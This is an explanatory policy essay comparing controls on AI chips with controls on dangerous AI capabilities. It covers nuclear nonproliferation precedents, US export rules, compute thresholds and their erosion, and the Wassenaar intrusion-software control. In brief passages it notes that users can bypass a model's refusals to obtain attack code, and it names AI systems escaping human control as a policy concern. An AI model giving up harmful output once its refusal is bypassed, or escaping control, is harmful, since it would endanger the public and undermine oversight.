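# Controlling the spread of dangerous AI capabilities rather than AI hardware

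## Nonproliferation, export control and AI capability: the basics

Capability-based control restricts an AI model based on what it can do, whatever hardware the developer used. Most policy so far targets hardware instead. Governments limit who may buy the advanced chips, chipmaking tools and computing services that companies need to build and run large models. A capability-based control applies when a model has a *dangerous capability*, meaning something it can do, or help a person do, that could cause mass harm. The standard examples are building a biological weapon and breaking into critical networks.

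Both approaches take most of their vocabulary from two older fields, nuclear diplomacy and export law.

### Nonproliferation and the nuclear precedent

Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups, for example by refusing to sell enrichment equipment to a country without a bomb. Arms control means placing limits on those that already have the technology, as New START did by capping the Russian and American nuclear arsenals until it expired in February 2026. In practice, diplomats negotiate the two together, because countries that agree to go without a weapon want something in return from the countries that keep it.

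The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office) is a trade of that sort. A state counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. The rest promise not to acquire them and to open their civilian nuclear material to inspection. In exchange, all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all, including the five, undertake to negotiate towards disarmament. A party can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides its supreme interests are in jeopardy. Almost all states have joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan have not. The bargain is weakening. In May 2026 a review conference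 ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections using physical standards. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out a bomb. "Detection time" is the longest that may pass between a diversion of material and when inspectors discover it. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had inspection agreements in force in mid-2025. Suppliers run a parallel system through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 governments that cooperate without a treaty. The group keeps two control lists, one of items made for nuclear use and one of goods that also have other uses, such as machine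 tools and lasers. Each government decides its own licences, but when one refuses a sale it tells the others, so that the buyer cannot simply go to another member. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy. Both systems depend on scarcity, since a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can weigh.

### What there is to hold back in AI

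Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, object to nonproliferation for AI mainly because the core techniques are common knowledge and competitors face no physical bottleneck comparable to uranium. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that computing power comes fairly close to being one. Of the inputs to a model (data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power), only computing power consists of objects that an inspector can find and count. Its supply is also narrow, with a single manufacturer for some steps in making AI chips, compared with between 6 and 59 for each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list.

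The usual measure here is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 at 2×10²¹ operations and its successor GPT-4 at 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Training produces the *model weights*, a file of learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and sells access over the internet, while the developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the file for anyone to download.

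Sastry and colleagues concede that the comparison with uranium fails once a model is published. A person who steals a bomb design still has to find the uranium, but anyone who downloads a model has the finished product. Running it takes only moderate skill and far less computing power than training it did.

A government or a developer can therefore intervene at five points.

| Point of control | What the control withholds | From whom |
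|---|---|---|
| Chips | Data-centre processors and the machines that make them | Buyers in particular countries, above all China |
| Model weights | The trained file itself | Foreign buyers and thieves; with a closed model, everyone outside the company |
| Access to a running model | The ability to send it requests | Foreign nationals, or any customer the developer has not approved |
| Outputs | Particular answers, such as working attack code | Any user who asks, and rival developers who would train on the answers |
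| Know-how | What researchers know about building models | Foreign colleagues, employers and governments |

Chips are the easiest of these to withhold, because a chip can be in only one place. A weights file can be copied perfectly, so a single theft or publication can permanently end control over it. The research institute RAND has described five levels of security for AI companies, and a company at the third level could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders from stealing weights. Belfield wrote that no company had reached that level in September 2024, and stopping a capable state takes stronger security.

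Access to a closed model is easier to take back than a copy of the model. Customers send requests to the model, often through an API (a channel that lets one program call another), and receive answers. The model file stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can cut off a customer's access at any time.

A control on outputs is finer still. The model stays on sale, but the developer trains it to refuse certain requests or adds a filter. Another developer can still copy some of the model's abilities through *distillation*, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training a second model on the answers. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this to its products, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

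People take know-how with them when they move, so a government that wants to contain it has to restrict people. Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of nonproliferation whether they would stop researchers from moving between countries. They suspect that the demands would keep growing. A government that began with chips and found the dangerous abilities spreading anyway would restrict open-weight models, then API access, and would end by licensing each release. This is a political prediction, and a government could in principle stop at any step. But the prediction is right that the controls depend on each other, because vetting customers achieves little if anyone can download the same model for free.

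### How an export control works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of *dual-use* items, those with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations. A *control list* gives sensitive items a classification number. Whether an exporter needs a *licence*, meaning the government's permission for the transaction, depends on the item, its destination, its end use and its end user (BIS, 2024), so the same product may need a licence for one buyer but not for another. The rules cover goods, software and "technology", which here means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

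Because export controls cover information, an export can take place without anything crossing a border. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a *deemed export*. According to Stanford University's guidance for its researchers, *Deemed Export* (2021), a release can happen through reading a blueprint, having a conversation, or practicing under an expert's guidance. The rule has wide exemptions for permanent residents of the United States, people with protected status such as refugees, and, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, basic and applied research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish.

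For an AI company, the rule matters mainly for staff. If the weights are controlled technology, a foreign engineer who can open the file has probably received a deemed export. Customers see neither the weights nor the source code, and BIS said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting someone use software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, adds that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill suggests that not everyone thinks BIS already has that authority.

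The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the regulations also exclude software that its makers have already distributed widely. The obvious implication is that export law can restrict open-weight models only before they are published.

Adding an entry to the control list takes time. BIS can act faster by sending an *is-informed letter*, a private notice that one company needs a licence for stated transactions. The letter sets out the items or activities covered, the policy for judging applications and how to apply. A company that goes ahead without the licence faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other breach. The letter can cover items that were not previously controlled. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, ahead of its October rule on chip exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters,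 Lawyer Says* (2023). In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic about two of its models. The drawback is that a private letter doesn't show other companies what is controlled, as an entry on a public list would.

### What it means to say that a model "has" a capability

Unlike a chip, an AI model does not come with a specification of its abilities. They emerge from training, and the developer discovers them afterwards. Belfield grants that regulating capabilities would be more direct than regulating compute, but points out that people often learn of a capability only once the model exists, or even once the public is using it. By then someone may have stolen the weights. This is the reason for the *compute threshold*, a legal trigger based on the number of operations used in training. In 2024 Belfield named 10²⁶ as the emerging standard. Regulators can use this proxy to choose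 which models to examine, before or during training, but it does not establish what those models can do.

In practice, people judge a model's capabilities by what testers have managed to get it to do. Specialists call this work *elicitation*. The result depends on the prompts, the tools the testers connected (such as a web browser or a program that runs code) and any extra training they gave the model. Success is good evidence that the model has a capability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a more skilled or more patient team might have succeeded. A refusal doesn't show that the ability is missing either. A model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, and a user who bypasses the refusal can then obtain the code.

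*Uplift* is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it, so it depends on what they could already use. Automated tools for finding security flaws outperformed unaided humans for years before language models were used for the task, as Kapoor and Narayanan observe, and anyone could download them. In biology, they stress that an attacker who has the information still has to obtain materials and equipment, and needs practical skill that is hard to pick up from text. Models can still provide uplift, but a test of what a model knows does not directly measure what a person could do with it. Anyone who sets a *capability threshold* (a stated level of dangerous capability at which a safeguard or restriction is to apply) therefore has to decide whether it refers to what the model knows or to what a person could do with the model.

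### Three aims behind one word

People who speak of nonproliferation in AI may want to deny capabilities to rival states, deny them to terrorists and criminals, or prevent anyone from building systems that escape human control. These aims overlap, but a measure that serves one can be nearly useless for another.

When the concern is a rival state, the goal is to stay ahead of it, so delaying the rival is useful even if it eventually catches up. Restricting hardware is a sensible way to do this, because a state needs many chips to develop its own *frontier models* (those among the most capable in existence at a given time). But states are also the hardest adversaries to shut out, because they have money, engineers and spies. Kapoor and Narayanan think states can match frontier capabilities within months.

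Terrorists and criminals mostly use models that others publish or sell rather than training frontier models themselves, so the controls that affect them are those on weights, access and outputs. Rules based on nationality miss criminals who are citizens. A national lead in AI does not help much either, since a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is just as dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues expect that abilities limited at first to a few rich developers will spread to people with less and less computing power as chips and algorithms improve. On that view, controls may delay terrorists and criminals from getting a dangerous ability, and to some extent determine who gets it first, but not prevent them from getting it. The value of the delay then depends roughly on what defenses are built in that time.

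Loss of control is a different problem because the danger may come from the developer's own system, with no thief, spy or malicious customer involved. An American company that trains a model in an American data centre for its own American staff exports nothing, so export law does not apply. Proposals to prevent loss of control therefore regulate development itself. Belfield proposes that companies notify their government before a frontier training run, later submit a risk assessment, and in time perhaps wait for approval. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would check that countries enforce these rules, and countries that joined would get access to advanced chips. This is at least as much arms control as nonproliferation, since the limits would fall first on the leading companies and countries.

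## Why limits on chips do not settle who gets a dangerous capability

Chip controls limit how much computing power a country or company can gather. Whether they also limit who gets a dangerous capability depends on how much computing power that capability takes, which falls every year. Helen Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive because developers keep building bigger ones, while matching a level of performance that somebody has already reached quickly gets cheaper.

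Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, uses this to distinguish two kinds of aim. A *frontier target* concerns only the most advanced systems at a given time, while a *fixed-capability target* concerns a set level of ability, such as helping a novice break into the power grid, however cheap that ability becomes.

Chip controls can serve a frontier target. The clusters that train frontier models may hold hundreds of thousands of leading-edge chips, and few buyers could assemble one unnoticed. Toner writes that the same controls are useless for preventing people from stacking eight graphics chips in a basement. Yet the misuse she has in mind, biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, calls for a fixed-capability target. She compares the problem to a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but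 eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Some people reply that having the best model matters even for misuse, since its owner can use it to defend against attackers with older ones. Toner accepts this in part. The argument seems weakest where defence is slow for reasons that have little to do with AI. Defenders with a better model may design a vaccine sooner, but factories still have to make it.

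### How quickly the computing cost falls

A capability that first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations can be reached with 10²³ once the compute it requires has fallen a thousandfold. If the requirement shrinks by a factor of *r* each year, that takes log 1000 ÷ log *r* years.

Estimates of *r* differ a lot. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates 16 or 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025, depending on the averaging method. It also cites a 2024 study that found about 3 for 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 6.

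| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Source of the rate | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | The 2024 study, as cited by MIRI | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 years |

Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They modelled ability as *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With *k* at 0.168, the compute needed for a given score falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The weak point is *k*, which they estimated from just twelve of Meta's Llama models. Across the three generations of Llama, this factor ranged from 1, meaning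 no fall, to 50.

MIRI's method is more direct. For each level of ability, its researcher drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least training compute to date. The slopes imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 2 and about 30,000 a year, though some of the lines pass through only two or three models. In the discussion under the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic blamed the high average on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, which he thought had used a lot of compute for their ability. When the researcher removed both, the average fell from 60 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic then withdrew the claim.

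The author expects a figure of about 20, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 200. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Based on these figures, the thousandfold fall would probably take two to four years, though it could take ten.

The calculation assumes that the rate holds steady for years and is the same for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt the second assumption. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models without the main inventions of that period and found that those inventions made training less than 10 times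 more efficient. When they added published estimates for inventions they had not tested, the total gain was still less than 100 times.

Most of the rest, they argue, came from two changes that help more as models get bigger. One was replacing the older LSTM network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was balancing model size and the amount of training data better. If they are right, much of the measured progress came from growing budgets, and developers with small budgets benefited less. Today's models already use both changes, so the next thousandfold fall would have to come from something else.

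The Epoch AI essay suggests that better training data explains most of the gains, but the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues did not cover data. They also used models with fewer than 30 million parameters (learned numbers), so their conclusions about 10²³ operations depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. One source of better data is distillation, in which one model learns from another. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 3% of the computing power.

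MIRI gives a more recent example of fast catch-up. Qwen3-30B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. A developer that is catching up can use every one of these savings, so a rate based on algorithms alone probably understates how fast it will catch up. The claim that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year looks well supported, but the claim that it falls sixtyfold does not yet.

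These estimates rely on general benchmarks, which developers can train towards, and don't measure any dangerous capability. A model that is skilled at guiding laboratory work may become cheap earlier or later than one that scores highly in mathematics.

### Other ways around a limit on chips

The newer Qwen model took less compute to train, but more to run because it wrote much longer answers. A model can often get further on a hard problem by working on it longer or by trying repeatedly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once, but only 10²⁴ in one that compensates by using more compute at run time.

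Compute thresholds in law attach no duty to this second kind of computing, which happens at run time. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The American reporting rule, since revoked, started at 10²⁶ training operations.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how the amount of computing used to run a model affects its performance, using up to 12 frontier models and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, they gave each model a budget of ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well past the usual budget, and there were substantial gains in separate cybersecurity tests too. Newer models usually got further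 with the large budgets than older ones.

This weakens training thresholds more than chip controls, because running a model also takes chips. A state that wants to run thousands of copies of a model needs a large data centre, while a criminal with a single target needs far less hardware.

A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them. Megaspeed International, a firm based in Singapore, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The firm is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in breach of American export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that chip smuggling is reportedly widespread and that Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serve as grey markets.

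Some dangerous systems don't need many chips. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) gives the example of Ukraine's armed forces, which use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models and run them on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip.

In biology, specialised models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, the source of the American reporting rule, set a threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general figure, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold means that the order's drafters thought one number could not cover both kinds of model, though it doesn't establish that biological models are dangerous at 10²³.

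### Whether compute thresholds track danger

Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, think officials never settled on a definition of the harm they wanted to prevent, and gradually came to treat computing power as the thing to control. Biden's order was justified by the risk of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but its threshold was an amount of computing. A threshold of this kind misses small models that are relevant to weapons, while covering large ones that have nothing to do with them.

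Limits on chips are also easy to bargain away. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. Within four months, under a new president, the department said it would rescind the rule, citing burdens on American industry and damage to diplomatic relations. As Gupta and Reddie point out, it did not address the misuse that the rule was supposed to prevent. In December 2025 the administration allowed sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. It did not have to show that the sales would pass a test of danger, because no such test had been agreed on.

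This account of how the rules changed is convincing, but the remedy has problems too. Gupta and Reddie want controls based on what a system can demonstrably do, measured with benchmarks that testers keep up to date. A government eager to sell chips could move a capability threshold just as it moved a compute threshold, or dispute the test results, though it would at least have to say which capability it was willing to let spread.

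Defenders of chip controls can accept much of this and still have a good case, because chips are far easier to control than abilities. Officials can count chips, and a shipment's processing power is the same whoever adds it up. By contrast, McFadyen and colleagues found that a model's score depends on how much computing the testers allow and whether they let it try again. A seller can also supply chips to one buyer and refuse another, while an ability spreads whenever someone copies the model's weights. Because few firms can make advanced chips, as Sastry and colleagues showed, a handful of governments can regulate the supply, but the number of developers that can produce a given capability grows as it gets cheaper. Chip controls can also take effect before a model exists, which is too early to test its capabilities.

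Even an imperfect limit on chips causes some delay. Suppose controls leave a developer with a tenth of its rivals' computing power, but its methods are equally good. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, the developer reaches that capability about 1.3 years after its rivals. If it falls by a factor of 60, the delay is under seven months. This may be valuable to a government trying to keep a lead over a rival state, because the delay recurs with each generation of models. But if the government is trying to keep a particular capability from terrorists, the delay happens only once.

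The experience of the Chinese developer DeepSeek can be read as evidence that chip limits work or that they don't. Chatham House acknowledges evidence that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but the controls did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals.

Few of these critics want to abolish compute thresholds. Ansari would keep them as a first screen for models that may be highly capable. Chatham House proposes combining them with limits on what users may ask a model and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. It argues that evading all of these at once is much harder than evading one. Chips may also help governments verify each other's promises.

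### The November 2026 chip rule

The United States tightened its chip controls again with an interim rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that a supplier already needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to a company headquartered in China wherever the chips were going. The new rule covers Chinese companies that rent the chips from someone else.

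A supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a restricted company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the amount as 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked data centres. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies when the company rents the computing power through an intermediary.

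BIS had earlier considered that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. The new rule avoids that question by requiring a licence for the chips. It can apply even to chips already installed in a foreign data centre, if the centre later starts serving restricted companies on this scale. A data centre that already does so has 90 days to obtain a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that BIS will presume the supplier knew of the prohibited use if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers.

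Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, although recipients with American headquarters are exempt if they report monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. While extending controls on hardware, the rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, which the government had never enforced.

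The licensing trigger equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. At that speed, 750 of them would need more than four years to complete 10²⁶ operations, but only about a day and a half to complete 10²³. The limit is sensible for a rule aimed at frontier models, because a Chinese company that stays under it has little hope of training one. But the company still has plenty of computing power for any capability that now requires a thousandth of the computing it once did. The rule does not cover a criminal group in Europe at all.

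Donald Trump has described his chip policy in similar terms. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he suggested the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. The article also gives some support to Gupta and Reddie's charge. Trump put off tougher limits before meeting Xi Jinping that week, and told reporters he did not want to insult China just before arriving. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict certain chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead.

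### Falling costs and the controls on weights and access

As training a given capability takes less computation, controls on capabilities weaken, just as controls on chips do. While a capability takes 10²⁶ operations, only a few companies hold weights worth stealing, and a government can cover most of the ways to get the capability by asking those companies to guard their weights and vet their customers. At 10²³ operations, the eight chips in Toner's basement could do the training in about five months if they were H100s running at full speed. In practice it would take longer, and the person in the basement would still need data and skill. But many companies and universities have far more than eight chips, and any of them could train an equivalent model without the original weights. Security at the first developer's data centre would then no longer keep the capability from anyone who could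 get the newer model.

Controls on access and outputs may slow the fall in cost a little. If part of that fall comes from distillation, a developer that stops rivals from training on its model's answers makes them do more of the work themselves. This works only while every developer with a comparable model does the same. If one company publishes its weights, as the Chinese developer of Kimi K3 did, everyone else has a model to copy.

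Capability-based controls do have an advantage early on, because they can apply to a model that helps with biological weapons and leave a harmless one of the same size alone. Keeping the controls effective for longer requires watching more developers each year, including small ones. Toner describes this increasingly invasive regime in her uranium comparison. She would use the period before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to build defences against it.

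## The 2013 export control on intrusion software

In December 2013 the 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, agreed to restrict trade in tools for secretly breaking into computers, which they defined by what the software does. Scher (2026) regards this as the nearest precedent for several states jointly controlling exports of a type of software (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). The main difficulty was that people who defend computers use much the same tools and knowledge as people who attack them.

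### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and succeeded COCOM, the committee through which Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Members maintain two common control lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods. They normally meet once a year in Vienna and decide by consensus, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Each government then writes the changes into its own law and decides which exports to license. The arrangement has no inspectors, and nobody can penalise a member that makes a change late or interprets it differently from other members.

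The Wassenaar Arrangement's members included the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China or Israel (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2012). Because decisions need consensus, Russia can block any addition to the lists. It has reportedly blocked additions for several emerging technologies since it invaded Ukraine. The research institute SIPRI finds that a growing number of states have responded by adopting controls outside the arrangement. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the European Union added its own entries in 2025, including quantum computers and very powerful chips, and a second group in November 2026. American and European officials have discussed carrying on without Russia, an idea called "Wassenaar minus one" in WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). The members still meet, and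 they updated the lists again in 2025 (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2025).

### What the 2013 entry covers

France and the United Kingdom proposed the change, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States update*. They had in mind spyware for police forces and intelligence agencies, which Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) calls "state trojans" or "lawful malware". The operator prepares malicious code and plants it on a target's computer or phone, where it hides itself while the device appears to work normally.

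A program must meet two conditions to count as "intrusion software". First, it must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures. One such countermeasure is sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed-off part of the machine.

The second part requires that the program, once past these defences, either extract or alter data, or change the normal course of another program so that that program carries out instructions from outside. The second option describes an *exploit*, code that uses a flaw in a program to take control of it. Notes to the definition exclude several kinds of legitimate software, including debuggers, copy protection and programs for tracking lost equipment.

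The definition contains no numbers, whereas the control on computers has a numerical limit. In the same round of changes, the members raised that limit from 3.0 to 8.0 "weighted teraflops", a measure of processing speed, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013). A computer maker can calculate whether its product exceeds the limit, but a security company has to judge whether its product is designed to do what the definition describes.

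Having defined intrusion software, the members did not put it on the control list. They listed three things related to it instead:

- systems and equipment for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software (entry 4.A.5);
- software for the same purposes (4.D.4);
- technology, in the sense of technical know-how, for developing intrusion software (4.E.1.c).

The 2013 control covers the equipment that makes and directs spyware, not the spyware itself. John King, a British export control official, explained why in a briefing published as the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). Every instance of intrusion software is different, and if the spyware itself needed a licence, taking any infected device abroad could be an export violation. A journalist who flew abroad with an infected phone would be exporting spyware without knowing.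 By controlling the equipment instead, governments could regulate the companies that sell spyware without also regulating the people it infects.

This design is hard to follow. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, attributed part of the confusion about the entry to the separation between the definition and the list of controlled items. A reader who looks up "intrusion software" finds a description of something that needs no licence. The third item adds to the confusion, because an exporter can send intrusion software without a licence but may need one to explain how to write it.

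According to King, the controls cover a toolkit that lets police copy data from a suspect's computer without alerting its antivirus program. They also cover commercial penetration-testing software, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weak points. They do not cover samples of malware, or open-source penetration-testing software, which is exempt because the lists exclude anything in the public domain. A commercial tool may therefore need a licence when an open-source tool that does the same job does not.

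The entry would probably not cover a general-purpose AI model that can write exploits, since its developer did not specially design it for that. It might cover a model that someone had modified for that purpose.

### The American draft of 2015

The US Bureau of Industry and Security published its draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, on 20 May 2015. Exporters would need a licence for every destination except Canada, and almost none of the usual exceptions would apply. The draft explicitly covered penetration-testing products. It also treated companies' unpublished research on security flaws and how to exploit them as technology for developing intrusion software.

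BIS would normally refuse a licence for any item that had or supported "rootkit" or "zero-day exploit" capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. BIS would treat applications for American subsidiaries and for the governments of a few close allies favourably. In other cases officials would weigh security and foreign policy, including human rights.

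Security researchers objected because the draft made it easier to tell everyone about a flaw, attackers included, than to tell the one company that could fix it. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's product and writes a short program that takes control of the product, to prove that the flaw is serious. The program probably counts as intrusion software, which the draft would let her send abroad. But her notes on how it works are unpublished research on exploiting a flaw, so she would need a licence to email them to the company. She would not need one to post them on a public website, because American export rules do not apply to published information.

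Under the deemed-export rule, discussing such research with a foreign colleague in the same office could also require a licence.

BIS acknowledged that it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked companies whether the rule would harm their legitimate research and their ability to protect networks. It received almost 300 comments, some of them from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015) and a coalition that included the Open Technology Institute (2015). Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, thought the draft lacked strong and clear protections for security research.

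The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the criticisms under three headings. Many commenters thought the entries were too broad and described their targets inaccurately. Many also expected a heavy licensing burden on ordinary security work. Others warned that the control on know-how could cripple legitimate research.

Part of the trouble came from the American reading of the text. In a July 2017 briefing, King listed reports to "bug bounty" programmes, through which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws, as *not* controlled. The members had not yet agreed an exemption for such reports, so British officials seem to have thought that the original wording already left room for researchers. American officials, however, had drafted a rule that covered much of what researchers do. The arrangement has no court to settle which reading was right.

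### The exemptions of 2017 and the rule of 2021

The United States dropped the draft and renegotiated the control's text with the other members in 2016 and 2017. The arrangement published the results in December 2017.

| Part of the entry | In 2013 | After the renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Those that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software | Those that generate, command and control, or deliver it |
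| Know-how | Technology for developing intrusion software | The same, except for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response |
| Update software | No exemption | Exempt if it provides only basic updates that the system's owner or administrator has authorised |

"Command and control" is the security industry's term for directing malicious software on a machine that an attacker has broken into, and it is narrower than "communicate with". BIS lists the new wording among the changes of December 2017, but King's slides from that July already contain it, so the members had probably agreed on it at their December 2016 meeting.

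The exemption for know-how matters most to researchers. "Vulnerability disclosure" means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed. "Cyber incident response" means giving the people handling an attack the information they need about it. Under these definitions, the researcher in Texas can email her notes to the German company. The exemption would not cover selling the same notes to a spyware firm, because the firm does not intend to fix the flaw.

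The exemption covers only know-how. Penetration-testing tools stayed on the list, and the United States dealt with them through a domestic licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, in its interim final rule of 21 October 2021. The rule was due to take effect in January 2022, eight years after the original agreement, although Wassenaar members are supposed to implement changes as soon as possible.

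The licence exception lets companies export the listed items to most of the world. It does not cover embargoed countries, or most government buyers in countries that the US government considers a security or proliferation concern. In the more sensitive of these countries, it also excludes private buyers other than banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies. Exporters cannot use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission.

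BIS estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year of the newly listed items would qualify for the exception and about 50 would need a licence application. It derived these rough figures from general statistics on technology exports. If they are about right, the exception frees roughly 95% of the shipments from needing a licence application.

### Whether the spyware trade shrank

There is little evidence on whether export controls slowed the spyware trade, and what there is suggests that the trade grew. Chatham House says that brokers and resellers have reportedly helped the spyware industry expand despite regional export controls and trade bans, but it gives no figures. Growth would not prove that the controls had no effect, since the industry might have grown faster without them.

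Still, the effect is probably small. The entry requires a licence, but governments are free to grant one, and their own police and intelligence services often buy the same products. Israel, where the Pegasus spyware maker NSO Group is based, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and licenses exports under its own law. A reseller can also buy from a company in one country and supply a customer in another, which makes it harder for the licensing government to know who will use the product.

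### The encryption controls of the 1990s

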